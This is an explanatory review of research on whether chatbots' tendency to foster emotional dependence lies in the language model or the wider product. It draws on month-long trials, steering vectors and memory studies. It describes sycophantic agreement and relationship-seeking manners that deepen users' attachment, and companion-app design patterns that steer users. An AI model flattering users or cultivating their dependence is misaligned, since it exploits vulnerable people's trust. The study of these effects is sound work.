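# Whether Fostering Dependence Is a Trait of the Language Model or of the Whole Chatbot Product

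## The parts of a chatbot product and what it means to place a tendency in one of them

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most today run on a language model, a trained network that continues the text it is given. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI present the chatbot as a friend, a partner or a character. General assistants such as ChatGPT do not, but people confide in them too. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, most of them with a general-purpose system. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, cite lower figures from American surveys, in which 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship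 and 10% for emotional support or advice.

Some of these people come to need the chatbot. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises one account from Reddit. The user, who was isolated and under strain, exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion chatbot over more than a year. Then an update made its replies more distant. The user felt rejected, grieved as if they had lost a person, though they knew they had not, and left.

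A chatbot product has many parts, often from different companies, and the update could have changed any of several. Saying that the chatbot made this person dependent therefore doesn't identify which part was responsible. This matters in practice because a laboratory that tests a model on its own will miss whatever the rest of the product adds, and a regulator who looks only at the app may miss what the model brings to every other app that uses it.

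### Dependence, reliance and sycophancy

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a continued need for it, shown by distress at separation, loss of control over use, or withdrawal from other people. Researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a 1-to-5 scale that covers distress at separation and the feeling of needing the chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a report on the same research programme, identifies this scale as the ADS-9, a form of the Affective Dependence Scale. Both works use a separate scale for problematic use, which is compulsive use with bad consequences. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) develops a questionnaire specifically for chatbots, based partly on reports that losing the AI's memory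 felt like a breakup.

Other measures rely less on what people say about themselves. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. At the end of the study, they also offered participants a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took some of the participants' own time. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, five annotators searched transcripts of 114 conversations that Character.AI and Replika users had donated, looking for 14 kinds of behaviour that may signal overreliance.

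These instruments do not all measure the same thing, and people use the word "dependent" even more loosely in everyday speech. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compares young adults who call themselves dependent on AI with those who do not. On the statement that they always need chatbots to be available, the self-described dependents had a median score of 2.5 out of 5, and the others had a median of 1. Both groups had a median of 1 on the statement that they were emotionally dependent, although the distributions differed. Many people who say they depend on a chatbot evidently mean that they use it for much of their work.

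Ordinary reliance means turning to a tool to get things done and trusting what it produces. The LLM-D12, a questionnaire on dependency on language models, distinguishes this from emotional reliance. Its items, as printed in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026), include one that calls the chatbot a "go-to for assistance in decision-making" and another about whether it helps the person feel less alone. With decision aids, the point where reliance becomes overreliance is fairly clear: the output is wrong and the person accepts it anyway. Nguyen and colleagues observe that emotional support has no such point, because comfort isn't right or wrong in the same way. They consider emotional reliance excessive when it becomes compulsive, shuts out other people or reduces the person's autonomy. Neither affection for a chatbot nor heavy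 use meets that standard. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a study of Reddit posts that probably come from teenagers, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) likewise separate frequent use from problematic use by looking for loss of control, bad consequences and the displacement of things the person values.

Sycophancy is a separate tendency, and a single reply is enough to show it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as affirming a user's beliefs, preferences or self-image at the expense of independent judgment or needed correction, and explicitly excludes warmth, politeness and fitting empathy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) calls agreement sycophantic when the user's claim is false. For example, a reply is sycophantic if it agrees with a user that 18 − 12 = 5.

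No such formula exists for dependence, which can occur without sycophancy. A chatbot might never endorse a falsehood and still become the only thing someone talks to at night. Sycophancy can also occur without dependence, as when a chatbot flatters a poor business plan for a user who never comes back. The two are still related. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people trusted a sycophantic model more and were more willing to return to it. Although the title uses the word "dependence", willingness to return is much weaker than distress at separation.

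Dependence cannot be detected from a single reply because it develops over an interaction history, the whole sequence of a user's exchanges across sessions. Suppose a chatbot answers a sad message by saying it is always there. Sent once, this reply is harmless and perhaps kind. Sent for the hundredth time in a month, to someone who has meanwhile stopped calling friends, it may be fostering dependence. A rater who saw only the hundredth reply would give it the same mark as the first.

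In their transcripts, Nguyen and colleagues found at least one overreliance behaviour in 63.2% of conversations but in only 9.8% of users' turns, and observable harm in 10.5% of conversations. The 114 transcripts are weaker evidence of how overreliance builds up over time than their number might suggest. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable dates, chat histories averaged 92 days, but the median was only a tenth of a day, or about two hours.

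Kirk and colleagues provide better evidence on the effect of time. They randomly assigned people to chatbots that differed in how relationship-seeking they were, meaning how much they showed emotion, claimed experiences and professed interest in the user. They detected no effect of a single session on people's wish for AI companionship a month later. After four weeks of weekday sessions, the relationship-seeking versions had raised that wish by about 6 points on a 100-point scale.

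### One evening message

When a user of a companion app writes that their day went badly and that nobody else would understand, several parts of the product act before a reply appears, and others act the next day.

Software first assembles the prompt, which is the text the model receives. Character.AI published a library for this step, and the *Prompt Poet* page on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, documents a 2024 version. The page describes a prompt as a function of a template, the data that fill it and a limit on length. In the example for Character.AI's own characters, the prompt begins with a timestamp and the character's name, title and description. Next come a longer definition of the character, a description of the user's persona, any pinned message and the chat so far. The prompt ends with the character's name and a colon, and the model writes what follows. The user did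 not type most of this text. The part that sets out who the character is and how it should behave is called the system prompt or, on platforms like Character.AI, the character description.

When a chat exceeds the limit, the software has to cut some of the text. The library's sample template allows it to remove messages but never the instructions to the character. The character therefore stays intact even after the software has removed parts of what the user told it.

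The product fills that gap with stored memory. It saves facts about the user, such as a sister's name or last week's quarrel, and puts them back into the text when they seem relevant. Replika users can edit or delete individual stored facts, according to Vodafone's guide to the app, and can write a backstory and choose personality traits for their companion. Fitting replies to one person in this way is called personalization. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, don't change during the chat, so anything in a reply that is specific to the user has to come from the text the software supplied.

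Then the model runs, and its weights determine how it continues that text. Companies set the weights in stages. In an undated post called *Creating a safe Replika experience*, Replika described a model that had learned from more than 100 million dialogues. The company then trained it further on users' upvotes and downvotes, and on a few hundred staff-annotated sample answers about difficult subjects. This training and the character description partly determine whether the chatbot only consoles the user, says it missed them or suggests phoning a friend.

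Users do not always see what the model wrote. A product can generate several candidate replies and have another program choose one, by whatever criterion the company prefers. Replika's post described a classifier that sorted messages from both sides as safe, unsafe, romantic, insulting or about self-harm. For self-harm, the company stopped using generated text and instead retrieved an answer from a set that people had prepared. According to a Replika help page, the app combines the company's own language models with those of other firms and with scripted dialogue. "The model" can therefore be several models, and some of the text users see was not generated by any of them.

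The reply appears in an interface. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial became an erotic roleplay phenomenon* described Replika's interface as a log in the style of text messages beside an animated 3D figure whose name and gender the user could choose. The interface also had the upvote button and a "Get Help" button that led to crisis lines and calming exercises.

A notification can start a conversation while the user is thinking about something else, which no reply can do. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of companion apps, found that every app had some default setting that took up users' time or money or reduced their privacy. In some apps, notifications were on by default. When the user opens the app, an offer to subscribe may appear before the chat. The auditors counted 100 design patterns that steer users' choices. More than half made one option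 easier to take than another, typically with a large "subscribe" button and a small "X" to decline. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that users had run into limits on dialogue, and interprets these limits as a step towards charging for the interaction itself. Some apps in the audit selected a paid chat model by default although free ones were available, so a decision about money can change which model writes the replies.

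*Emotional Engagement by Design* (Bittner, Skrzyppek and Ostern, 2025) divides the product differently, sorting the features of companion chatbots under the AI's identity, the structure of the interaction and the level of emotional engagement. This scheme suits describing what users perceive, but it is less suited to finding causes, because a single perceived feature, such as language that adapts to the user, may come from the weights, the character description and the memory at once. Tracing a cause requires a list of parts that someone could change separately.

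### What the user brings

The user is also a cause. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who scored high on dependence at the first measurement tended to score high at the end. But the first measurement came after a week of chatting, so it may already include some effect of the product. The subject of the conversation matters too. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to discuss emotional and personal matters and others to discuss British policy. The emotional topics raised reliance, which included wanting to bring problems to the AI between sessions and acting on its advice, by 8.61 points out of 100.

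In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of companion apps talked once a week to a plain study chatbot. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but by the third week their views of the two had begun to converge. This suggests that users carry a way of relating to chatbots from one product to the next. The study measured perceptions, not dependence, and it cannot show how a first attachment forms because every participant already had a companion.

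The product may still be partly responsible. When an app presents a character as a devoted partner, it invites a certain kind of conversation, so a user who then talks about loneliness has only partly chosen the subject.

### Cause, remedy and responsibility

People who ask whether the model or the product is to blame usually have three questions in mind, which can have different answers: which part causes the effect, which part someone could change to reduce it, and who is accountable for it.

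Replika's post explains that training a model to handle a newly sensitive subject takes time, so the company used prewritten scripts in the meantime. The problem was in the model's weights, but the quickest fix was outside them. With dependence, too, the quickest fix could be somewhere other than the cause. If loneliness brings someone back every night, the company cannot remove the loneliness, but it can stop the afternoon notification. Even if that helped, it would not show that the notification caused the dependence.

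Responsibility depends on further facts, such as who knew of the risk, who could act, who profited, and what the company had promised. The model's developer, the app company and a character's creator may be three separate parties. A developer may still be responsible even if the same model behaves well in other products, because it may have known how a particular customer was using the model.

Whether a company intended a feature is a poor guide to whether it causes dependence, because a by-product of training may have a large effect on users while a feature added on purpose may have none. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, reports on a 2025 workshop where thirteen researchers listed features that they thought trigger emotional reliance and sorted them into deliberate choices and by-products. The group classed instant response and emotional consistency as deliberate,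 and training on human feedback as a by-product. It placed maximising engagement, meaning how much and how often people use the product, near the border between the two. These are the opinions of a small group, not evidence about what causes dependence.

### Changing one part at a time

The basic way to test whether one part causes dependence is to change that part, hold the rest fixed, and see whether dependence changes. Let *D*(*m*, *p*) be the average dependence, after a fixed period, among people randomly assigned to model *m* in product *p*, where *p* covers everything except the model. Then *D*(*m*₁, *p*) − *D*(*m*₀, *p*) is the effect of replacing model *m*₀ with *m*₁ in that product, and *D*(*m*, *p*₁) − *D*(*m*, *p*₀) is the effect of changing the rest of the product from *p*₀ to *p*₁ while keeping the same model.

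If users of *m*₁ become more dependent in one product after another, that is evidence for placing the tendency in the model. If dependence stays high in *p*₁ whichever model runs inside it, that is evidence for placing the tendency in the product. It is also quite possible that *m*₁ raises dependence in a product with long memory and a romantic character but has no effect in a plain chat window, in which case the effect depends on both the model and the product.

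The same reasoning applies within the product. Each part has its own version of the test, and often its own owner.

| Part | Who usually sets it | A change that leaves the rest alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's developer, sometimes the app company | Swap the model; keep prompt and memory |
| System prompt or character description | The app company or the character's author | Rewrite it for the same model |
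| Stored memory and personalization | The app company, partly the user | Switch it off for a random half of users |
| Choice among candidate replies | The app company | Rank the same candidates by another criterion |
| Interface | The app company | Show the same replies with and without the avatar |
| Notifications | The app company, or a user who finds the setting | Send them to a random half of users |
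| Subscription | The app company | Vary the price or the message limit |
| Topic and situation | The user, with encouragement from the product | Assign topics at random; record how people start out |

The comparison has to run for weeks, because dependence takes time to form, and it has to measure dependence itself rather than minutes of use.

Both of the month-long trials cited above apply the test to the chatbot's manner, but they change that manner in different ways. Kirk and colleagues used one model, Llama-3.1-70B, and made it more or less relationship-seeking with a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. They varied memory and topic separately. Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o throughout and changed the system prompt to make its voice version more engaging or more neutral. Either training or a paragraph of instructions can produce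 a warm manner, so the manner is not itself a part of the product. An experiment showing that warmth deepens attachment therefore doesn't show where the warmth in a given commercial app comes from.

Comparisons of finished products leave even more possible causes. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research group FAR.AI, reported an average of 15.1 warning signs per trial in companion apps and 5.0 in general language models. This difference is useful to anyone choosing or regulating an app, but it can't be attributed to any one part of the product, because companion apps may differ from general models in weights, prompts, memory and commercial aims all at once. The Reddit user whose companion turned cold faced the same problem, since an update to the weights and an update to the hidden instructions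 can look alike from outside.

The model and the product are harder to tell apart when a company trains its aims for the product into the weights. Replika's post described how this can happen without anyone planning it. Users upvote replies that agree with them, the company trains on the votes, and the model starts to agree too much. If someone then copied those weights into a plain chat window with no voting button, avatar or notifications, the model would still agree too much. The swap test would correctly place the tendency in the model, even though it came from training on votes collected through the product.

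General-purpose models may have picked up a relationship-seeking manner in a similar way. Kirk and colleagues note that developers typically train on preferences from single interactions, when relationship-seeking replies are most appealing. They also used GPT-4.1 to score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. They offer the training as a possible explanation, but the trend alone cannot confirm it. Swapping models shows which part of the product has a tendency at the time of the test. Learning how it got there would require training the same model with and without the suspected reward, or seeing the company's records of what it rewarded.

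## Two month-long trials that varied the chatbot's manner, its memory and the topic

Two randomized trials published in 2025 come close to the test described above. Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, ran one with British adults. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the other with ChatGPT, as Fang and colleagues report. Neither trial varied the language model, so neither can show that some models foster more dependence than others. Both varied how the chatbot talked and what people discussed with it, and the British trial also varied whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

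### Steering the chatbot's manner

The British team needed a chatbot whose warmth they could set precisely and keep constant, so they used a steering vector. A language model such as Llama-3.1-70B passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it to the activations at one layer changes what all the later layers compute, and so changes the reply, without changing the model's weights.

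Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a simple way to find such a vector, which is to subtract the model's activations when it does not display a trait from its activations when it does. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs instead. Three language models wrote thousands of test cases, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Another model graded the cases, and the team dropped the 11% that scored too low. Training then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more probable and the relationship-avoiding reply less probable, and subtracting it did the reverse. The team trained 32 such vectors on two sizes of Llama and kept the one that changed the model's manner most while harming the coherence of its replies least. That vector acts at layer 31 of the larger model.

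Steering replaces the activations at that layer, *h*, with *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is the vector and λ is a number the experimenters choose. They set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model has its ordinary manner. At −1 its replies are cold and formal. At 1 they are strongly relationship-seeking, with jokes and more and more disclosures about the supposed speaker. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different settings. Their ratings of warmth rose linearly with λ, while their ratings of coherence showed no such trend.

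The team also compared steering with written instructions in the prompt. One unit of λ raised an automated score for relationship-seeking by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale. The equivalent step in a prompt's wording raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by only 0.78 in GPT-4o. A manner set by a prompt was also easy to undo. When simulated users asked partway through for a different style, such as acting more like a tool, the prompted models' scores changed by about 4 points. The steered Llama's score, at settings slightly stronger than the trial used, changed by less than 0.25. Llama without the vector responded to these requests much as the prompted models did, so participants at the middle setting could have changed its manner by asking. The main analysis therefore compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones and leaves out the middle one.

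The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used only values of λ between −1 and 1, but its warmer versions probably also agreed with people more, and that agreement may have caused some of the attachment that followed.

### The design of the British trial

Of the 2,028 adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation, about 400 of them at each setting of λ. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the researchers paid them by the hour.

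A second random draw decided the topic. Half the participants discussed emotional and personal matters, choosing each time from 25 topics about health, career and relationships. The other half debated British policy with a chatbot that argued in favour of each proposal. A third draw decided whether the chatbot had memory. If it did, GPT-4o summarised each conversation, including facts about the user, their feelings, the advice they had received and anything the chatbot had claimed about itself. Software added these summaries to Llama's system prompt with an instruction to use them. For everyone else, the chatbot had no record of earlier conversations. Because the three draws were independent, researchers can estimate the effect of each factor by averaging over the other two.

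Participants rated the chatbot after every conversation and answered questions about attachment on Fridays. Separation distress is a single weekly rating of sadness at the end of the conversations, and reliance covers wanting to take problems to the AI and using its advice. All these scales run from 0 to 100.

Averaged over the month, the warm versions raised separation distress by 6.04 points compared with the cold ones, the feeling of being understood by 10.34 points, and reliance by 2.71 points. They also raised comfort in sharing personal thoughts by 2.47 points. This comfort was already high, averaging 68.2 across all versions, so people did not need a warm chatbot to confide in one.

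### Growing attachment, fading appeal

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired somewhat of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones a little more. They never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

Separation distress, by contrast, rose by 1.92 points a week across all groups, while the feeling of being understood fell by 1.70 points a week. Both changes were faster with warmer chatbots. Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to have it again). The two normally go together, but when wanting persists while liking fades, people may keep pursuing something that no longer pleases them much.

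Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot altogether. In earlier weeks, participants who said they were sad that the week's conversations were over still expected more the following Monday. Part of the increase may therefore reflect the permanent ending rather than a steadily growing bond. The ending doesn't explain the gap between the warm and cold versions, since both groups faced it.

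Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1. Engagement, the wish for future AI companionship and the tendency to see the AI as a friend followed the same pattern. The researchers compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. People may be put off when a machine displays heavy emotion or claims to have lived through things. A company that tested only its most effusive character could therefore underestimate the effects of a milder one.

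The team graded the steered Llama the same way as the 100 models in its survey, so commercial systems can be placed on the same scale. The median model released in 2025 scored like Llama at λ = 0.28, which lies between Llama's ordinary manner and the setting with the greatest effect. This comparison relies on automated grading of single replies, and nobody in the trial talked to the other models. Still, it suggests that many general-purpose models are already fairly warm before an app company gives them a character to play.

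### Goodbyes and the number needed to harm

When participants learned at the end of the study that the servers would shut down, 44% chose to say goodbye to the chatbot. Those who did had reported much more separation distress than those who left (65.6 points versus 35.9), which suggests that the choice partly reflects attachment.

Saying goodbye also reflects manners. Goodbyes were most common at moderate warmth, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, so the warm and cold groups did not differ detectably on average. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings, perhaps because some had hoped for a kinder ending.

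The researchers also estimated whether each participant's liking for the chatbot and separation distress rose or fell over the month. Both rose in 45.2% of people and both fell in 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the chatbot more but felt less sad when conversations ended. The remaining 23.0% came to like it less but felt sadder when conversations ended, and the researchers treat this combination as a sign that dependency may be forming.

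They express the effect of each condition on this last group as a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must meet a risk factor for one additional person to show the outcome:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected among the exposed − share affected among the others)

The number is 23 for warm versions compared with cold ones, meaning that the share of people with the worrying combination was about 4.3 percentage points higher in the warm group. It is also 23 for emotional topics compared with political ones. It is 11, or about 9 percentage points, for people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional topics compared with people who had neither.

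The word "harm" overstates what these figures show. The outcome is a pair of trends, not a diagnosis, and the basic classification counts a slight trend the same as a steep one. Warm versions also started out more appealing, so users' liking for them had further to fall. That alone would put more of their users among those whose liking declined.

On this measure, the effects of warmth and emotional talk seem to add up, with no sign that they reinforce each other. The two separate increases of 4.3 points total 8.7 before rounding, very close to the third figure of 9 points for both together.

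Attachment did not come with a measurable loss of wellbeing either. The warm versions left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, though this benefit shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or social connection. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. A comparison with participants who had only one session suggests that the policy debates improved emotional health somewhat and the emotional conversations did not change it.

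### Comparing manner, topic and memory

Manner and topic affected different things, as the trial's monthly averages show.

| Measure (0–100) | Warm versus cold manner | Emotional versus political topic |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is | +7.40 | +0.55 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 | +6.66 |
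| Wish for future AI companionship | +5.83 | +7.50 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.48 | +5.72 |

Emotional topics raised reliance about three times as much as the warm manner did, but the questionnaire makes that comparison uneven. Someone who has spent the week debating policy has much less advice to act on than someone who has talked about a difficult job, whatever they feel about the chatbot. Some of the 8.61-point gap between topics may therefore come from how well the questions suit the topic. However, the gap widened from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth, and a mismatch that was there from the start does not readily explain that growth.

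Reliance of this kind is also only loosely related to emotional dependence. Separation distress is more closely related, and the warm manner clearly increased it. The article lists understanding, reliance and self-disclosure as the forms of attachment that emotional topics deepened, but not separation distress. The trial therefore supports the narrower conclusion that talking about personal matters led people to bring more of their problems to the chatbot, and that a warm manner made them sadder to leave it.

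Memory had surprisingly little effect, although participants noticed it. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants whose chatbot had memory gave an average rating of 83.6, compared with 33.0 among those whose chatbot did not. Memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their wellbeing. It made them see the AI as slightly more of a friend, by 2.98 points, and as slightly more conscious, by 4.53. Kirk and colleagues describe the effects of memory as mostly null, apart from improvements in some signs of a relationship.

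The results suggest that a warm manner may give users the illusion of being remembered. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points higher for seeming to remember them. A user's remark that a companion "knows me" is therefore weak evidence that stored memory created that impression.

The null result also has limits. The memory consisted of summaries of short conversations over one month, whereas a companion app may store years' worth. Half the participants with memory had discussed only policy, and a chatbot that recalls someone's view on a policy question is unlikely to affect them much. A small effect on attachment also doesn't rule out a larger one on sycophancy.

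Memory might matter mainly in combination with warmth. A chatbot that remembers a user's divorce and asks after it tenderly could have an effect that neither memory nor tenderness has alone. The trial's design could test this, and the statistical model included a term for it. Leaving out the terms for time and for differences between individuals, the model has the form

*Y* = *f*(λ) + *aP* + *bD* + *c*(λ × *P*) + *d*(λ × *D*)

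Here *Y* is an outcome such as separation distress, *f*(λ) is the curved effect of warmth, *P* is 1 for people whose chatbot had memory and 0 for the others, and *D* is 1 for emotional topics and 0 for the others. The coefficient *c* measures how far the effect of warmth depends on memory. The article's main text gives no estimate of *c*. The equation also has no term for memory combined with topic, although memory seems most likely to matter when people confide something personal. The published averages are therefore compatible with memory having little effect in general but a larger effect in a warm companion app.

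### What steering can locate

The vector acts inside the network, so one might conclude from the differences between the warm and cold groups that the tendency to foster attachment lies in the model's weights.

But participants saw only the replies, and a warm manner can come from a system prompt as well as from training. The team's comparison did show that prompts set it less precisely and less stably. An app company that runs an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, could also add a steering vector. The unsteered Llama changed its style when asked, so users can request warmth too. If identically worded replies affect people the same way whatever their source, the trial shows what a warm manner does in any product that has one.

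The trial also left out much of what surrounds a commercial chatbot, including notifications, subscriptions and avatars. The researchers decided when people talked and for how long, so the trial could not observe loss of control over use, one of the main signs of dependence. Its participants were a cross-section of the adult public, whereas the people at most risk may be a small and unusual minority. A commercial app could have stronger effects than the trial's chatbot, but its users choose whether to start and when to stop, so paid participants who stay to the end may not resemble them.

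The comparison between one session and a month of them is weaker than the rest. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. The chatbot's warmth was randomly assigned within each group, but people were not randomly assigned to the groups. People in the long trial also stated their wish for future AI companionship on the day of their last conversation, while the single-session group did so after weeks without the chatbot. A single session could have had a small effect that had faded by then. The goodbyes allow a better comparison, because both groups chose whether to say goodbye right after a conversation. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session.

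### ChatGPT for 28 days

The OpenAI and MIT trial gave 981 people access to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more engaging one. Separately, they randomly assigned each person to have conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any subject they liked. This made nine groups of roughly 109 people. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

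Accounts of this trial differ because the team revised its analysis. MIT Media Lab's web summary, *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, follows the first version. It links personal conversations to more loneliness but less dependence at moderate levels of use, and says that non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions. In that analysis, the trial detected no change in dependence from giving people a voice to talk to, making the voice more engaging or choosing the kind of conversation.

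This result conflicts less than it seems to with the British one, where manner did matter. The engaging voice got its manner from a system prompt, and when the British team used prompts to change the manner of GPT-4o's text replies, the change was only about a third as large as in the steered Llama. If speech behaves like text in this respect, the engaging and neutral chatbots may not have differed much. The American groups were also smaller, with about 330 people for each way of talking, while the British comparison had some 800 people with warm versions and 800 with cold ones. The American team also first measured dependence after a week of use, so an analysis that adjusts for that first score could hide an effect that had already appeared. An engaging voice may still deepen dependence, but the trial gives no positive evidence that it does.

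People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot did have worse outcomes at the end, including greater dependence. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and MIT Media Lab states that the design cannot establish causation for duration of use or for personal factors. Heavy use may make people dependent, growing dependence may make people use the chatbot more, or something else, such as loneliness or a bad month, may cause both. MIT Media Lab also reports that people who attach easily to others, and those who saw the AI as a possible friend, were more likely to experience bad effects, which fits the third explanation at least as well as the first. To test whether heavy use causes dependence, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, for example by limiting half the participants to ten minutes a day.

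### Heavy users and voice conversations on the live service

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* adds an analysis of ordinary use to the trial. To protect privacy, language models rather than people searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional content, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. The team also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode for three months and compared them with a random sample of voice users. Each heavy user had been among the mode's 1,000 most active users on at least one day.

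Most people's conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Heavy users' conversations generally showed signs of emotional content more often. In a survey with 4,076 responses, heavy users and other users gave broadly similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to feel distress when its voice or personality changed. Respondents volunteered through a pop-up on the website, so they may not represent either group well.

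In an earlier batch of almost 400,000 conversations, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. A voice model trained to sound human can't be the whole explanation, because the rates were slightly higher still in Standard Voice Mode, which turns speech into text, gets a reply from a text model and reads it aloud. The difference must come at least partly from the interface, the situations in which people prefer to speak or the kind of person who chooses voice. In the randomized trial, which assigned voice by chance, the revised analysis found that it had no significant effect on dependence or on the other three outcomes. The two findings could both hold, since emotional language in a conversation is not the same thing as a score on a dependence questionnaire. But because people in the earlier batch chose whether to use voice, even a tenfold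 difference there is poor evidence of what voice itself does.

### Changes in whom people turn to

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that most people start seeking comfort from AI without having planned to. Someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions being angry with a colleague and gets a sympathetic answer. The experience is better than they expected, so they think more highly of AI as a source of support and are more likely to go to it first next time. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder. Because a chatbot answers at any hour and never gets tired, friends may come to seem unreliable by comparison. According to surveys and company reports the paper cites, about a quarter of American users have turned to AI for emotional support, although such conversations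 make up only about 3% of those on ChatGPT and Claude.

Their main evidence comes from asking participants, at the start and end of the 28 days, whether they would rather talk about personal issues with a human or with an AI. Among people who had daily personal conversations, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Among people who talked about whatever they liked, the fall was 5.4% and the rise 9.5%. Neither preference changed much among people who discussed non-personal topics.

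If this is right, ordinary competent replies, available every day, would be enough to change where people take their troubles. This bears on whether dependence comes from the model or the product, because the participants used a general assistant, not a companion app. It had no romantic character, and no company was trying to sell them a relationship.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that ordinary exposure caused the change. People who discussed non-personal topics had the same daily exposure and hardly changed. Talking about personal things made the difference, which fits the British trial, where emotional topics produced greater reliance. The largest change also came in a group that was told to discuss personal matters, so those people did not turn to them by chance. The open-ended group is a better test of the researchers' explanation, and its preference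 for humans fell only half as much. Some participants also used the voice that the researchers had made more engaging, so the trial included some emotional design.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a stated preference may not match what people do. Full path dependence also requires each choice to make the same choice more likely next time, which two answers a month apart cannot show. To test for this, researchers would have to record, week by week, whom people turned to when something went wrong. Preferring an AI for some conversations is also far from needing it, and the same trial found no significant effect of topic on its dependence scale.

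The authors want rules on emotional support to cover general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps, and they want users to be notified when a conversation shifts from a task to emotional support. They would also limit how much a chatbot may remember between emotional conversations, because they argue that memory speeds up attachment. The British trial randomly varied whether the chatbot had this kind of memory and found little sign over four weeks that it sped up attachment.

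## Stored memory and user profiles: the same model with and without them

Memory is one of the easier parts of a chatbot to study on its own, because researchers can add or remove it without changing the model. Several teams did this in 2026 and studied the chatbot's replies rather than its users. They found that stored information about a user often makes a model agree with that user more, sometimes much more. There is little evidence on whether this extra agreement makes anyone dependent.

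### How persistent memory works

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a persistent memory system into three steps. Extraction, usually done by a language model, picks short statements out of a conversation, such as "is vegetarian" or "is thinking of leaving her job". When the user writes again, retrieval selects the stored statements that seem relevant. Formatting then writes them into the prompt, typically as a list.

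Products handle these steps differently. According to Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, ChatGPT can extract memories after each turn, while Claude does so at the end of a session. Many assistants also appear to skip retrieval and place everything they have stored in the system prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues write the resulting prompt as

*p* = [*M* ‖ *q*]

where *M* is the set of stored statements, *q* is the new question and ‖ means that the software joins the two texts. Switching memory off removes *M* and leaves the weights alone, so any systematic difference in the replies comes from the memory.

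Here is an invented example, which is not the output of any real system.

| | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the question | General instructions | The same instructions, plus: "Values her independence. Finds group events draining. Feels that colleagues take her for granted." |
| Question | "I skipped a colleague's leaving party without telling him. Was I wrong?" | The same question |
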